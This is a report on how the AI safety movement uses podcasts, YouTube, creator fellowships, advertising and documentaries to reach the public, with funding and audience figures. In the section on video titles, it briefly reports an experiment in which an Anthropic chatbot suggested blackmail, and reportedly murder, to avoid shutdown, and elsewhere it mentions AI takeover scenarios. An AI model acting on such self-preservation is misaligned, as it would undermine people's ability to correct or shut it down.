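# Media channels for AI safety advocacy and movement building

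## The channels, their makers and their purposes

The AI safety movement is a loose network of researchers, campaigners, donors and volunteers who want to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. For about a decade, its donors focused mostly on elites. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that they spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the danger seriously. More recently, parts of the movement have turned to the general public through podcasts, YouTube videos, TikTok clips, a cinema documentary and advertising. Most of this is advocacy media, meaning media made to advance a cause. The term applies whether or not the content is accurate, and it covers AI companies' campaigns as well as safety groups'.

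### What advocates fear and what they ask for

Advocates share a worry about people losing control of AI. Engineers train modern AI systems on large amounts of data rather than writing them line by line. Kaste (2025) explained for NPR, the American public radio network, that this has made it harder to "align" AI, meaning to keep it in step with human interests. Advocates think developers may build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, before anyone knows how to align it, and that such a system could kill everyone.

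Some people inside the companies agree. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance was above 10% within a decade. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) compared his estimate with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something about as bad at 5%. But the Inquirer's reporters wrote that most experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger. The survey result and the reporters' claim are compatible, since a researcher may give a 5% chance to an eventual catastrophe and still find talk of an imminent one unfounded.

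Advocates ask for very different things. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) calls for attention, urging the world to make extinction from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *John Mecklin on AI as an existential story* (2023), the signatories kept the statement to 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. Other groups want regulation. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, a web page for viewers of the documentary of the same name, lists principles that include testing before release, a duty of care for AI companies and limits that countries set together.

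In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, collected signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the first signatories the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon from the American right, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

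### The kinds of channel and who pays for them

Interview podcasts are among the older formats. *The Cognitive Revolution*, hosted by Nathan Labenz, is close to an ordinary media business. *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025), which tries to work out what donors get for their money, puts the podcast's revenue at about $500,000 over two years against costs of about $750,000, including the value of the host's time. Campaign groups also run podcasts. ControlAI, a British nonprofit founded by Andrea Miotti, began one with the episode *Avoiding Extinction with Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy*.

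Explainer videos depend more heavily on grants. Robert Miles, who had been making them for about ten years by 2025, received roughly $300,000 over three years from the Long-Term Future Fund. Rational Animations, which makes animated films, told Abramovitch and Chen that its grants totaled almost $4.4 million. The largest share they could trace, about $2.8 million, came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, uses a third model, the in-house studio, and makes the channel *AI in Context* with its own staff and a hired film crew.

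Short clips are cheaper. One TikTok creator who posts about one clip a day, many cut from podcasts, asked donors on the funding site Manifund for $2,000 a week. Other creators had an audience before they took up the subject. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mainly about AI and jobs, was a fellow of the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley that required members to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through its own scheme for digital creators, which has a planned budget of $100,000 a month, according to its application form.

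Documentaries cost more and come out rarely. The movement's main example is *The AI Doc*, which the film company Focus Features released in American cinemas in March 2026. Newsletters are cheap and frequent, and they go to people who have already subscribed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered the superintelligence petition, which by then had more than 50,000 signatures. The 80,000 Hours newsletter goes to 500,000 people.

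In the two remaining channels, advertising and newsroom reporting, the movement pays to reach somebody else's audience. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese essay on who manufactures anxiety about AI, put the Future of Life Institute's spending on one advertising campaign at $8 million. The campaign ran in key American states and included mothers describing their children's suicides. The essay is a hostile secondary account, so the figure needs some caution. In newsroom reporting, Tani's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (2026) reported in October that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the movement will spend $10 million on journalism about AI. The journalists are supposed to choose and report their stories without direction from the funder.

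### Owned, earned and paid media

Publicists sort exposure by how a group gets it. Owned media consists of channels the group runs itself, such as its newsletter or YouTube account. Earned media is coverage that other people choose to give. Paid media is exposure the group buys.

ControlAI has drawn far more views by paying for videos with established creators than by posting on its own YouTube channel. All the videos on its channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total. A single video that it paid another creator to make with it drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show *SciShow* that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. In both cases, ControlAI was paying to reach an audience that other people had spent years building. Owned channels can still draw large audiences while they are new. *AI in Context* was also new in 2025, and its first long video drew 8.9 million views.

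Earned media costs a group nothing to place, but the group gives up control of the presentation. For example, Jon Bateman opened a Carnegie Endowment podcast interview with Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by describing him as one of the world's leading "AI doomers", a term that opponents use as an insult.

One person can supply more than one kind of coverage. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind *SciShow*, took ControlAI's sponsorship for that programme. Green also interviewed an author of Soares's book on a personal channel, without sponsorship. Green urged followers to watch an *AI in Context* video too, a recommendation that 80,000 Hours describes as a surprise. Green leans towards the view that "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

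Grants to independent creators do not fit the scheme well. The creator owns the channel and usually picks the topics, but the money comes from a donor with a cause, and viewers may have no way of knowing this.

### Reach, engagement and influence

Reach is how many people were exposed to a work, and for how long. Engagement is what they visibly do with it, such as finishing it, commenting, sharing it or subscribing. Influence is the change in beliefs, actions or policy that would not have happened without the work.

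The first long *AI in Context* video, for example, dramatises *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters in which AI development runs out of control within a few years. Its reach was 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watching, according to 80,000 Hours' review of its video programme at the end of 2025. Engagement came to about 363,000 likes and roughly 197,000 new subscribers, or one for every 45 views. The team had almost no evidence of influence, and wrote that it lacked good data on who was watching or whether the video changed anyone's behaviour. Platforms count views and likes automatically, but measuring influence requires a comparison with what people would have done otherwise, which platforms don't provide.

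### What a channel is for

Whether numbers like these are good depends on the purpose, and there are at least four.

Some channels recruit. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched or liked best, and all of them named Robert Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of Miles's videos. Yet by Abramovitch and Chen's estimate people had spent only about 530,000 hours on those videos in a decade, well under half of what the *AI 2027* film gathered within months. If the goal is more researchers, a few thousand of the right viewers may be worth more than millions of others. (Three people's recollections are thin evidence, of course, and some of them might have found their way into the field anyway.)

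Other channels, such as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter and many long interviews with researchers, inform people who are already in the field or near power. It is hard to decide which channels count as AI safety channels. Chen wanted to include Dwarkesh Patel's interview podcast because important people follow it, but Abramovitch left it out because few of its episodes deal with AI safety.

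A third purpose is to shift public opinion, though advocates disagree about what needs to change. Miotti of ControlAI speaks of a "massive awareness gap", which suggests that people have not heard the argument. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours thinks they largely accept it but do not yet care enough about the issue. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) pointed to large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia who already believe AI is advancing dangerously fast. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, behind jobs and human relationships. That finding is consistent with both views, but they call for different responses. Advocates would need to explain the argument to people who have never heard it, and to give people who agree but do nothing a reason to care more.

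The fourth purpose is to put pressure on legislators, directly or through their voters. Wiblin argues for the indirect route on the grounds that politicians fear public opinion, and most of all fear being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. A video made for this purpose has to end with a request, but 80,000 Hours admitted that it had not worked out what it wanted its viewers to do.

### A short history

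Writers on specialist blogs such as *LessWrong* were debating superintelligence by the late 2000s. Podcasters and Robert Miles brought the subject to a somewhat larger audience in the 2010s. *The Social Dilemma* (2020), a Netflix documentary about social media, made the founders of the Center for Humane Technology widely known before they turned to AI.

AI safety reached the general press in 2023. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) recounts that in March, Elon Musk and others called for a six-month moratorium on training the most powerful models, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that stopping the danger might require an airstrike on a rogue data centre. Yudkowsky also argued his case for hours on Lex Fridman's and Dwarkesh Patel's podcasts that spring. The extinction statement followed in May.

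Video became the leading channel in 2025, when 80,000 Hours and the BBC World Service both had unusual success with films about *AI 2027*. *The AI Doc* opened in March 2026. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning on X. The warning reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The Pentagon rejected it, according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). Within three weeks, public radio had released On the Media's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026) and McQue's guide to the rival camps, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026).

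### The industry's own media

AI companies and their investors run campaigns too. Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to President Trump have funded super PACs, American groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections. These super PACs accuse "doomers" of holding back American progress. WIRED (2026) reported that Build American AI, a pro-industry group, sent creators sample lines about beating China. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from a watchdog group that investigates the industry, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had "likely" been paid to promote articles, most of them favourable to AI companies. Some corporate spending is ordinary marketing, such as the payments described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT*.

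More than one side of the AI debate may have hidden sponsors. The physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said in September 2026 that a lobbying firm had offered her money to make a video from a prewritten script warning that AI would destroy humanity. She said the firm would not name its client and that she refused the offer.

The two camps also share some financial backers. Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, were also early investors in Anthropic, and the industry's super PACs argue that the regulation the movement wants would favour that company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and critic of its safety practices, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but sees a real risk that many advocates are "too cozy" with the companies to propose anything that would hurt them much.

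## How podcasts and online video win and keep an audience

Most viewers of an online video are likely to come from a platform's recommendations, regardless of who paid for the video. Podcasts depend much more on existing subscribers, so they grow more slowly, and podcasters and video makers face different temptations.

### How a platform finds viewers for a video

YouTube's home page suggests videos, each with a title and a thumbnail (a small still image). YouTube records what share of the people shown a video there click on it (its click-through rate) and how long they then watch. If the first people shown a video click often and keep watching, the recommendation system shows it to more people, starting with those who have similar viewing habits. Otherwise, it shows the video to fewer people. This continues for as long as the video is up, so a video that does poorly in its first week can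 still become popular later. The feeds on TikTok and Instagram work in much the same way, except that clips play automatically, so the opening seconds have to attract viewers instead of a thumbnail.

A title that promises too much can backfire because disappointed viewers leave, but a title can make a huge difference even to a video that delivers. Drew Spartz, whose channel *Species* has more than 300,000 subscribers, posted a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail buried in Anthropic's research paper. It then became a hit, with 10 million views. Spartz told the story at an event for content creators in Berkeley, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and the video might have become popular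 anyway. Still, creators will conclude that the most alarming detail in a paper may attract more viewers than its main finding. Spartz has since moved away from industry news towards stories about how superhuman AI might take over, which he says appeal to "the most primal caveman emotion".

### Podcasts and the bond with a host

Podcast apps recommend shows too, but a lot of listening starts from a subscription. The listener follows a show once, and the app delivers each new episode. New listeners tend to arrive because a friend mentioned the show, because a guest told their followers about an episode, or because they heard the host on another podcast.

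Growth of this kind takes years. *The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, which Rob Wiblin has mostly hosted, had about 127,000 subscribers across Spotify, YouTube and Apple Podcasts after eight years, according to *Changes to the 80k podcast*. *AI in Context*, from the same organisation, gained about 197,000 subscribers from one film. OutlierKit's *80,000 Hours YouTube channel analysis* puts the lifetime total for the organisation's main YouTube channel at 9.9 million views across 451 videos, and the *AI 2027* film alone has now passed 10 million. (The comparison flatters the film. An interview with Wiblin can run for three hours, while the average view of the film lasted less than ten minutes.)

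Subscribing also means less on YouTube, where a subscriber's home page mixes the channel's new videos with many others. After two films, the *AI in Context* team listed subscriber count among the things that probably matter little to a video's success. Some people in the movement care about it a great deal. *Subscriber count graphs of popular youtubers on ASI risk*, a post on the forum *LessWrong*, treats the growth of YouTube channels as exponential and ranks such graphs "among the most important graphs in human history". The growth of *AI in Context* does not look exponential, since its second film brought in only about 50,000 subscribers.

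Podcasts have an advantage in keeping an audience. In a 1956 essay on radio and television performers, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl named the "para-social" relationship. The performer speaks as if to a friend, appears at regular times and shares small confidences. Audience members come to feel they know the performer, who has no idea who they are. They can stop watching, but they cannot reply or change how the relationship works. Podcasts suit this bond unusually well because listeners hear the same voice every week, often for hours and often through headphones.

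Advertising rates are some indirect evidence that listeners trust hosts more than they trust the makers of short clips. One creator of long AI safety videos estimated that a view of a long video earns 10 to 100 times as much as a view of a short clip, from both advertisements and sponsors, and that podcasters can charge even more. This creator had decided against making clips because they thought clip makers could hardly get viewers to buy a product, let alone attend a protest. But rates also depend on things other than trust, since a long video has room for more advertisements and a show with rich listeners can charge more whatever they think of the host.

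The bond does not depend on the host being right, so a likeable host can pass on a mistake as easily as a fact. A host also can't necessarily use the bond to win support for a cause. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, an account of a bootcamp for creators, quotes a prediction by Tyler Alterman, who used to work professionally in the effective altruism movement and now makes videos. He expected that if a pop star like Ariana Grande suddenly took up AI safety, the change would be jarring and would alienate many of her fans.

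### How 80,000 Hours makes *AI in Context*

*AI in Context* is the best-documented attempt to win a mass audience for AI safety. The team expected its first film, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. It had 178,000 by the third day, according to a comment under *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*.

The film took about nine weeks to make. The team spent three to four weeks on the outline and script, three days on the shoot and four and a half weeks on editing. It hardly had to look for a subject because the *AI 2027* scenario already existed. The next film, about a 2025 incident in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", took eleven weeks, partly because the team needed up to three weeks to settle on a topic. Each film took roughly 450 hours of staff time and cost between $160,000 and $175,000 including that time, or well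 under a dollar per hour watched.

Writing is the slowest part. On both films the team was still changing the script at the last minute, so it had to reshoot scenes and record new voiceovers. For the shoot it rents a studio, hires a director of photography, a lighting technician, a sound operator and assistants, and uses professional cinema cameras. One round of editing can produce more than 200 comments, on anything from the length of a cut to whether a scene needs reshooting.

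The film's style was partly luck. The team was aiming for an ordinary explainer like those from the news site Vox, but Phoebe Brooks, who produced and edited the film, came from the film industry, and the presenter, Aric Floyd, is a former actor. The result looked more like cinema than like other YouTube videos, and many commenters praised it for that. The team also gives a lot of credit to Floyd's knowledge of the subject, which lets him present views he has worked out himself.

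The team picks stories that let it make technical points, rather than explaining them directly. Chana Messinger, who heads video at 80,000 Hours, argues that people remember a video's point better when it comes as a story, and that a story needs time, perhaps 20 minutes or perhaps 45. But a story can leave out the reasoning. Matt Reardon criticised the *AI 2027* film mainly for not making an argument (others objected to its accuracy), and thought the MechaHitler film did better. For its third film, the team adapted *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, partly because it wanted to present a full case for worrying about loss of control at least once. It kept the book's fictional scenario but added interviews with people who hold a range of views on it, including a sitting congressman and a former adviser to President Trump.

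At launch, 80,000 Hours sent the *AI 2027* film to its 500,000 newsletter subscribers. Many of the first viewers came from the newsletter, which gave YouTube early data on clicks and watch time. The click-through rate then rose as YouTube recommended the film to other people. The team concluded that these new viewers liked the film even more than the subscribers had. But clicks show interest in a video's title and thumbnail, not whether viewers liked it, and better thumbnails may explain some of the rise.

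The AI in Context team puts a lot of work into its thumbnails, most of it after a film is out. *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* describes the routine. The team launches each film with a few thumbnails and uses YouTube's testing tool to show different ones to different viewers. Someone checks the results almost continuously for the first few days. If one version is winning, the team makes more like it, and if none is, it tries something quite different. Each film ends up with dozens of thumbnails. A test needs about six hours to settle, and the numbers at three hours are often misleading. The team usually leaves the title alone during a thumbnail test so that it can tell which change made the difference.

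Guessing in advance which thumbnail will do best works badly. At least two of the winning thumbnails for the first three films were made after launch, and the one time the team used paid advertisements to pick winners beforehand, the results did not match how the thumbnails performed on YouTube. Large text does well, and so do graphs, which surprised the team. Showing the host's face helps only some of the time.

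### Why the first film drew three times as many views

The MechaHitler film was a success by ordinary standards, but it got less than a third of its predecessor's views. These are the team's figures at the end of 2025, except for the minutes per view, which come from dividing hours by views.

| | *AI 2027* film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
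| Minutes watched per view | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| Average share of the film watched | 29% | 35% |
| Traffic from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |
| New subscribers | 197,000 | 50,000 |

The team has three guesses about why the MechaHitler film got fewer views than the channel's first film: people shared it less in group chats and on social media, its story trails off in the second half, and a new channel's second film is less of a novelty. It had also been out for three months less, but that explains little of the difference, because views of both films had fallen off by then.

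People watched the MechaHitler film for just as many minutes as *AI 2027*, saw a larger share of it, and clicked on it at a higher rate, so the table gives no sign that they found it duller. If YouTube promoted whatever had the best averages, the MechaHitler film should have done at least as well. But the averages depend on who sees a video. As YouTube shows a video more widely, it reaches people with less interest in the subject, who click less and leave sooner. A film that is shown mostly to a smaller, keener audience keeps better averages, so the lower figures for *AI 2027* may be a result of its success.

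Outside traffic made up 4% of one film's 8.9 million views, or about 360,000, and 1.1% of the other's 2.7 million, or about 30,000, so it directly accounts for only about 330,000 of the 6.2 million-view gap. Sharing could have had a larger indirect effect if early viewers who came through shared links prompted YouTube to recommend the film more widely.

Messinger had expected a drop before the MechaHitler film came out. An extraordinary first result usually depends partly on luck, so the next result is usually less extraordinary. That explanation fits the figures at least as well as any based on the films themselves, and two films are too few to separate the causes. The team also learned that recommendations from famous people may help less than people expect. Hank Green told his followers to watch the MechaHitler film twice so that YouTube would show it to everyone, but the team saw no obvious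 bump in its views. However, many commenters said they had subscribed because of him.

80,000 Hours has kept investing in video, doubling its video staff to four in late 2025, according to its *Half-year update*. Its podcast team has also borrowed from video, and planned to try episodes in 2026 in which a host explains a topic directly to the camera.

### Explainers, debates and borrowed audiences

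Other channels don't use a film crew. Robert Miles mostly explains research alone on camera. Rational Animations turns essays and stories into cartoons, which takes a team of artists. *Siliconversations*, another animation channel, has about 150,000 subscribers. On *Doom Debates*, Liron Shapira argues with guests about whether AI will kill everyone. A debate show is cheap to make and can attract the guest's followers, including some who disagree with the host.

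The Center for Humane Technology, a campaigning organisation, can use its podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*, to mobilise loyal listeners. On 23 March 2026, four days before *The AI Doc* opened in American cinemas, the podcast released an interview with the film's producers. The episode's page, Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"* (2026), urges people to take friends and family to see the film.

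Advocates can reach far more people as guests on general shows. For example, Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, discussed AI on Chris Williamson's interview podcast (summarised in StationLM's *#1079*). Listeners who trust the host extend some of that trust to the guest. However, the host chooses the questions, and the next episode is usually about something else. A campaign that wants repeated coverage has to keep finding new hosts or pay for a slot, as ControlAI did with *SciShow*. AI safety groups have also approached the people behind the science channel *Veritasium*, which has more than 20 million subscribers.

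In autumn 2026 some of the largest channels on YouTube backed Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a petition for a global slowdown of AI through international agreements. Its backers include Kurzgesagt, which makes animated science videos, and Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer. The site advertises "300M+ subscribers", which counts a person once for every channel they follow, and many subscribers will never see any particular post. Even so, a small fraction of that total would exceed the audience of every specialist AI safety channel. The Center for AI Safety is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers, and in October it announced three initiatives of its own to mobilise creators, the music industry and others (Center for AI Safety, 2026).

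### Grants and fellowships for creators

Few people can earn a living from AI safety videos alone. YouTube advertisements bring in roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views of a long video, according to the creator who compared prices for clips and long videos. At those rates, the *AI 2027* film would have earned between $27,000 and $89,000 from its 8.9 million views, well short of what it cost. Sponsors pay several times more, but a new channel has no audience to offer them, so donors make up the shortfall.

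The Future of Life Institute's scheme is among the larger ones, at a planned $100,000 a month. BlueDot, a nonprofit that runs introductory courses on AI safety, has given creators more than $200,000 in six months. It aims to triple that by the end of 2026, according to its *AI safety comms work that I would be excited to see*. BlueDot would rather teach AI safety to people who already write, film or edit well than teach researchers to make videos. It also wants larger grants to support excellent creators for years, as donors do for promising scientists.

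Fellowships also give creators training and company. Mox, a workspace in San Francisco, proposed one for 20 creators and advertised it to donors as "attention arbitrage", meaning that attention cost less than it was worth. The Frame Fellowship, a smaller program that ran from January to March 2026, paid for flights, housing, meals and production and gave each fellow a stipend (*The Frame Fellowship*). Austin Chen, one of its two founders, had worked with Abramovitch on the estimates of what donors get for their money, so he had helped to judge the value of AI safety videos before helping to produce more of them.

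Frame chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, by Chen's co-founder, reports that in eight weeks they made over 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views. That is about 27,000 views per piece, a respectable number for creators who mostly started small, though the whole cohort drew fewer views than the *AI 2027* film. Many fellows at least doubled their audience, and at least one grew twelvefold. Afterwards, 60% of the fellows won grants or contracts from funders such as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and BlueDot. The report counts this as a success, and it surely was for the fellows, but these funders belong to the movement, so their support shows that the movement liked the work and is little evidence of what the public thought.

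The second cohort began in September 2026 and ran for ten weeks, because the first fellows had found eight too short. Its 14 members were more experienced than the first cohort. *Meet the Fellows* introduces a former CNBC correspondent, an investigative journalist with decades of experience and the founder of a media company with over a million subscribers. Frame also placed several fellows with AI safety organisations to turn those groups' research into videos.

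In July 2026, Plz Don't Kill Us, a bootcamp partly funded by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, brought nearly 60 creators to Berkeley. Fellows lived rent-free for a month and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave. The videos did not have to mention AI. The organisers hoped that fellows would build followings by making whatever they liked, and that some would come to care about AI risks and raise them in their own way.

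Transformer found that most of the fellows did not go viral. The most watched video in the programme's feed was a sketch about a woman who has texted her ex-boyfriend. The standout video on AI was a TikTok by Avisha NessAiver, an experienced science communicator, which corrected false claims about how much water data centres use and drew more than 6 million views. That is an awkward result for an AI safety bootcamp, since the video defends the industry against one of the most popular criticisms of it, but it suggests that the organisers meant what they said about creative freedom. One organiser hoped the programme would deliver more views per dollar than advertising.

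The investor Marc Andreessen attacked the bootcamp as a "Berkeley lifestyle grift" with secret money behind it. His own venture capital firm, a major investor in AI, had just finished an eight-week course for content creators in San Francisco.

### Whether the audience already agrees

CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored fellows at Plz Don't Kill Us, doubts that such a programme can reach people who don't already share its founders' views, because it makes no moral argument about billionaires (for the left) or the family (for the right). *Transformer*'s reporter, whose publisher trains journalists to cover AI, thinks most people angry about AI resent Silicon Valley for intruding on their lives and aren't thinking about extinction. The reporter also thinks the public tends to see the organisers' circle as part of Silicon Valley. The fellows' videos mostly kept to that circle's way of thinking.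 An organiser said he would encourage videos arguing against taking extinction seriously, but the reporter watched hundreds of the fellows' videos and never saw one.

The figures for the *AI 2027* film rule out the objection that it reached only the already convinced, if that means people inside the movement. Even if all 500,000 people on the newsletter list had watched it once, they would have made up less than 6% of its views. Most of the other views came from YouTube.

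It is harder to dismiss the weaker objection that millions of a video's new viewers may have been inclined to agree before they clicked, since recommendation systems look for people who resemble those who already liked it. About 97% of the people who rated the *AI 2027* film gave it a like, as a sympathetic audience would, although people who dislike a video often leave without rating it. Some sceptics did watch. Commenters complained of fear-mongering and speculation, and some insisted that language models only predict text and can never become superintelligent. The team has no survey of what viewers believed beforehand. Messinger said in 2025 that the team was not yet concentrating on a target audience because it first wanted to find out whether it could make good videos.

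Creators with their own followings offer the best evidence that AI safety content is reaching new audiences. Janet Oganah, the Frame fellow who posts about AI and jobs, says that about 70% of her viewers are women and that her audience includes people in East Africa and the African diaspora. Avalon Warren had over 1.3 million followers on Instagram and TikTok for videos about hair, make-up and fashion before she joined Plz Don't Kill Us, and in July she posted about a security breach involving OpenAI. Hardly any of those followers can have followed her for AI safety, but the follower count doesn't show how many watched the video to the end or would watch another.

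It also depends on what people need to be convinced of. If Wiblin is right that most people already agree and only need to care more, then it is still useful to reach an audience that agrees. A podcast host whom listeners have trusted for years may be more effective at making them care than a film that millions of strangers watch for nine minutes.

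## Documentary films and the campaigns built around them

A cinema documentary usually reaches far fewer people than a hit YouTube film. But it gives organisations a reason to gather people in a room, and some campaigners value that more than a large audience. They organise an impact campaign around the film to produce social change, through activities such as screenings, discussion guides, partnerships and requests to viewers. The AI safety movement's main attempt at an impact campaign is built around *The AI Doc*.

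### Whiteman's coalition model

David Whiteman, a political scientist at the University of South Carolina, proposed a "coalition model" of documentaries' political influence in *Out of the Theaters and Into the Streets* (2004). In this model, a film has effects through everyone who helps to make, distribute or use it, as well as through individual viewers. People usually judge a political film by how many others saw it and whether it changed their minds, but Whiteman thought they were looking for a documentary's influence where it was least likely to be.

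A documentary can have effects before it is finished, because research and shooting bring producers into contact with activists, officials and local people. A finished film may help an activist group train its members, or prompt a legislator who has only heard about it to introduce a bill. Whiteman also expected most of the impact to be among people already working for change, rather than in the mainstream press.

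The model's standard example is *The Uprising of '34*, a documentary by George Stoney and Judith Helfand about a strike of almost 500,000 American textile workers. Seven workers were killed in Honea Path, South Carolina, and nobody in the town publicly acknowledged it for sixty years. Whiteman's *Impact of The Uprising of '34* follows the film from the point when a loose group of scholars, organisers and union activists asked Stoney to make it. The directors publicised a free telephone number to find witnesses. They showed rough cuts to labour groups, scholars and small-town audiences, and added a section on African American workers in response.

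Stoney and Helfand then asked hosts to hold "coalition screenings" that brought together groups such as unions, churches and schools. When public television broadcast the film in June 1995, they gave union members a discussion guide and encouraged them to invite their neighbours to watch. They avoided making a simple pro-union film because, they reasoned, if a union was one of the hosts, the audience would start talking about present-day labour issues anyway. In Honea Path, residents successfully pressed the council to approve a monument to the dead workers.

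Some of Whiteman's other cases involved small audiences. *Reel Impact*, which Whiteman wrote for Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes environmental campaigners in Wisconsin who carried televisions and video recorders into bars to show a film about proposed mines. A three-week tour of the film reached 1,100 people in 22 communities and helped persuade the state legislature to pass a moratorium on mining. In Chapel Hill, North Carolina, a residents' council sent federal officials an amateur video of the cockroaches and leaking pipes in its public housing. The town ended up paying for maintenance for the first time.

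Audience size would not have predicted those results. Center for Media & Social Impact (2007) drew the lesson from Whiteman that box office, audience size and viewers' attitudes are too narrow a test. But the coalition model makes success too easy to find, because if a film can work through producers, participants, activists, officials or reporters, its supporters can nearly always point to an effect somewhere. The Wisconsin groups would presumably have lobbied against the mines without a video, so it is hard to say how much the video added. Controlled experiments can isolate a film's effect on its viewers, but they mostly don't measure its effects through other routes.

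Helfand later co-founded Working Films, a nonprofit that links documentaries to campaigns. According to Baldwin's *That's Motivation! Working Films Reaches Out*, the group set a stricter test, counting a film as "working" only if people leave the screening and do something, such as write to a state representative, boycott a toxic product or at least re-examine their own prejudices.

### *The Social Dilemma*

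The Center for Humane Technology had some experience with documentaries and the campaigns around them from *The Social Dilemma* (2020), Jeff Orlowski's film about social media. The film's central figure is Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center and former design ethicist at Google. Another co-founder, Aza Raskin, also appears. The Center's website still includes a page about the film among its resources.

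More than 150 million people in 190 countries have seen the film, according to Harris's speaker biography, Milken Institute's *Tristan Harris*. The figure is promotional and can only be an estimate, because a streaming service can count accounts and hours but not how many people are watching. Even a third of that would be about five times the views of the *AI 2027* film.

Jeff Orlowski's *The Social Dilemma* cuts between interviews and acted scenes about a fictional family. An actor plays the software that controls a teenage boy's feed, plotting from a control room to get him back on his phone. These scenes make an invisible process easy to follow, but they also give a recommendation system human cunning, and critics thought they exaggerated how much control such systems have over people. In October 2020, Facebook published a rebuttal that accused the film of sensationalism and of leaving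 out current employees of the companies and experts with other views. Facebook had an obvious interest in criticizing the film, but nearly all the interviewees were critics of the industry.

Other reviewers objected instead that repentant insiders got most of the screen time, at the expense of researchers and activists who had never worked for the companies but had been warning about the same harms for years. Emily Bender later made a similar complaint about *The AI Doc*.

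The fame the film brought Harris and Raskin was, in Whiteman's terms, one of its clearest effects. A few years later, Hollywood producers talked to them, among others, about AI.

### How *The AI Doc* came about

Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang won Oscars in March 2023 for *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. In Focus Features' *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*, Kwan recalls that "a couple of guys from Silicon Valley" contacted them the week after the ceremony to warn them that AI was coming fast. He does not name the men, but he says a conversation with Harris and Raskin made him realise that companies were building and releasing the technology without a plan.

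The two producers wanted a film that would introduce AI clearly and entertain. They recruited people from *Navalny*, a portrait of the Russian opposition leader that had won that year's Oscar for best documentary. Its director, Daniel Roher, at first refused with an expletive, according to Silverstein (2026) in *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*. Even after he started work, he thought he had made a grave mistake.

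Roher conducted the interviews while his co-director, Charlie Tyrell, shaped the material off camera. Roher told TheWrap that at times 12 people were acting as directors, producers and editors at once. The five producers had different concerns. Wang cared about AI's environmental and social effects, Diane Becker fought for women and a wider range of voices, and Shane Boris worried that AI would strip humanity of wisdom. Ted Tremper had to fit everyone's ideas into one film. He also mapped who believed what in the AI world, and the team held preliminary interviews with about 140 people before filming more than 40.

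That is a kind of coalition, but a narrower one than Stoney and Helfand's. Kwan and Wang describe a balance among the filmmakers themselves, whereas Stoney and Helfand let unions and teachers comment on unfinished cuts. Kwan and Wang's approach still gave their team a large network of experts who knew about the film long before it opened.

### Who appears, and in what order

Roher's wife, the filmmaker Caroline Lindy, was expecting their first child, and he impulsively suggested telling the story through the pregnancy. Tyrell was about to become a father too. In the film, Roher asks many of the interviewees whether this is a good time to have a child.

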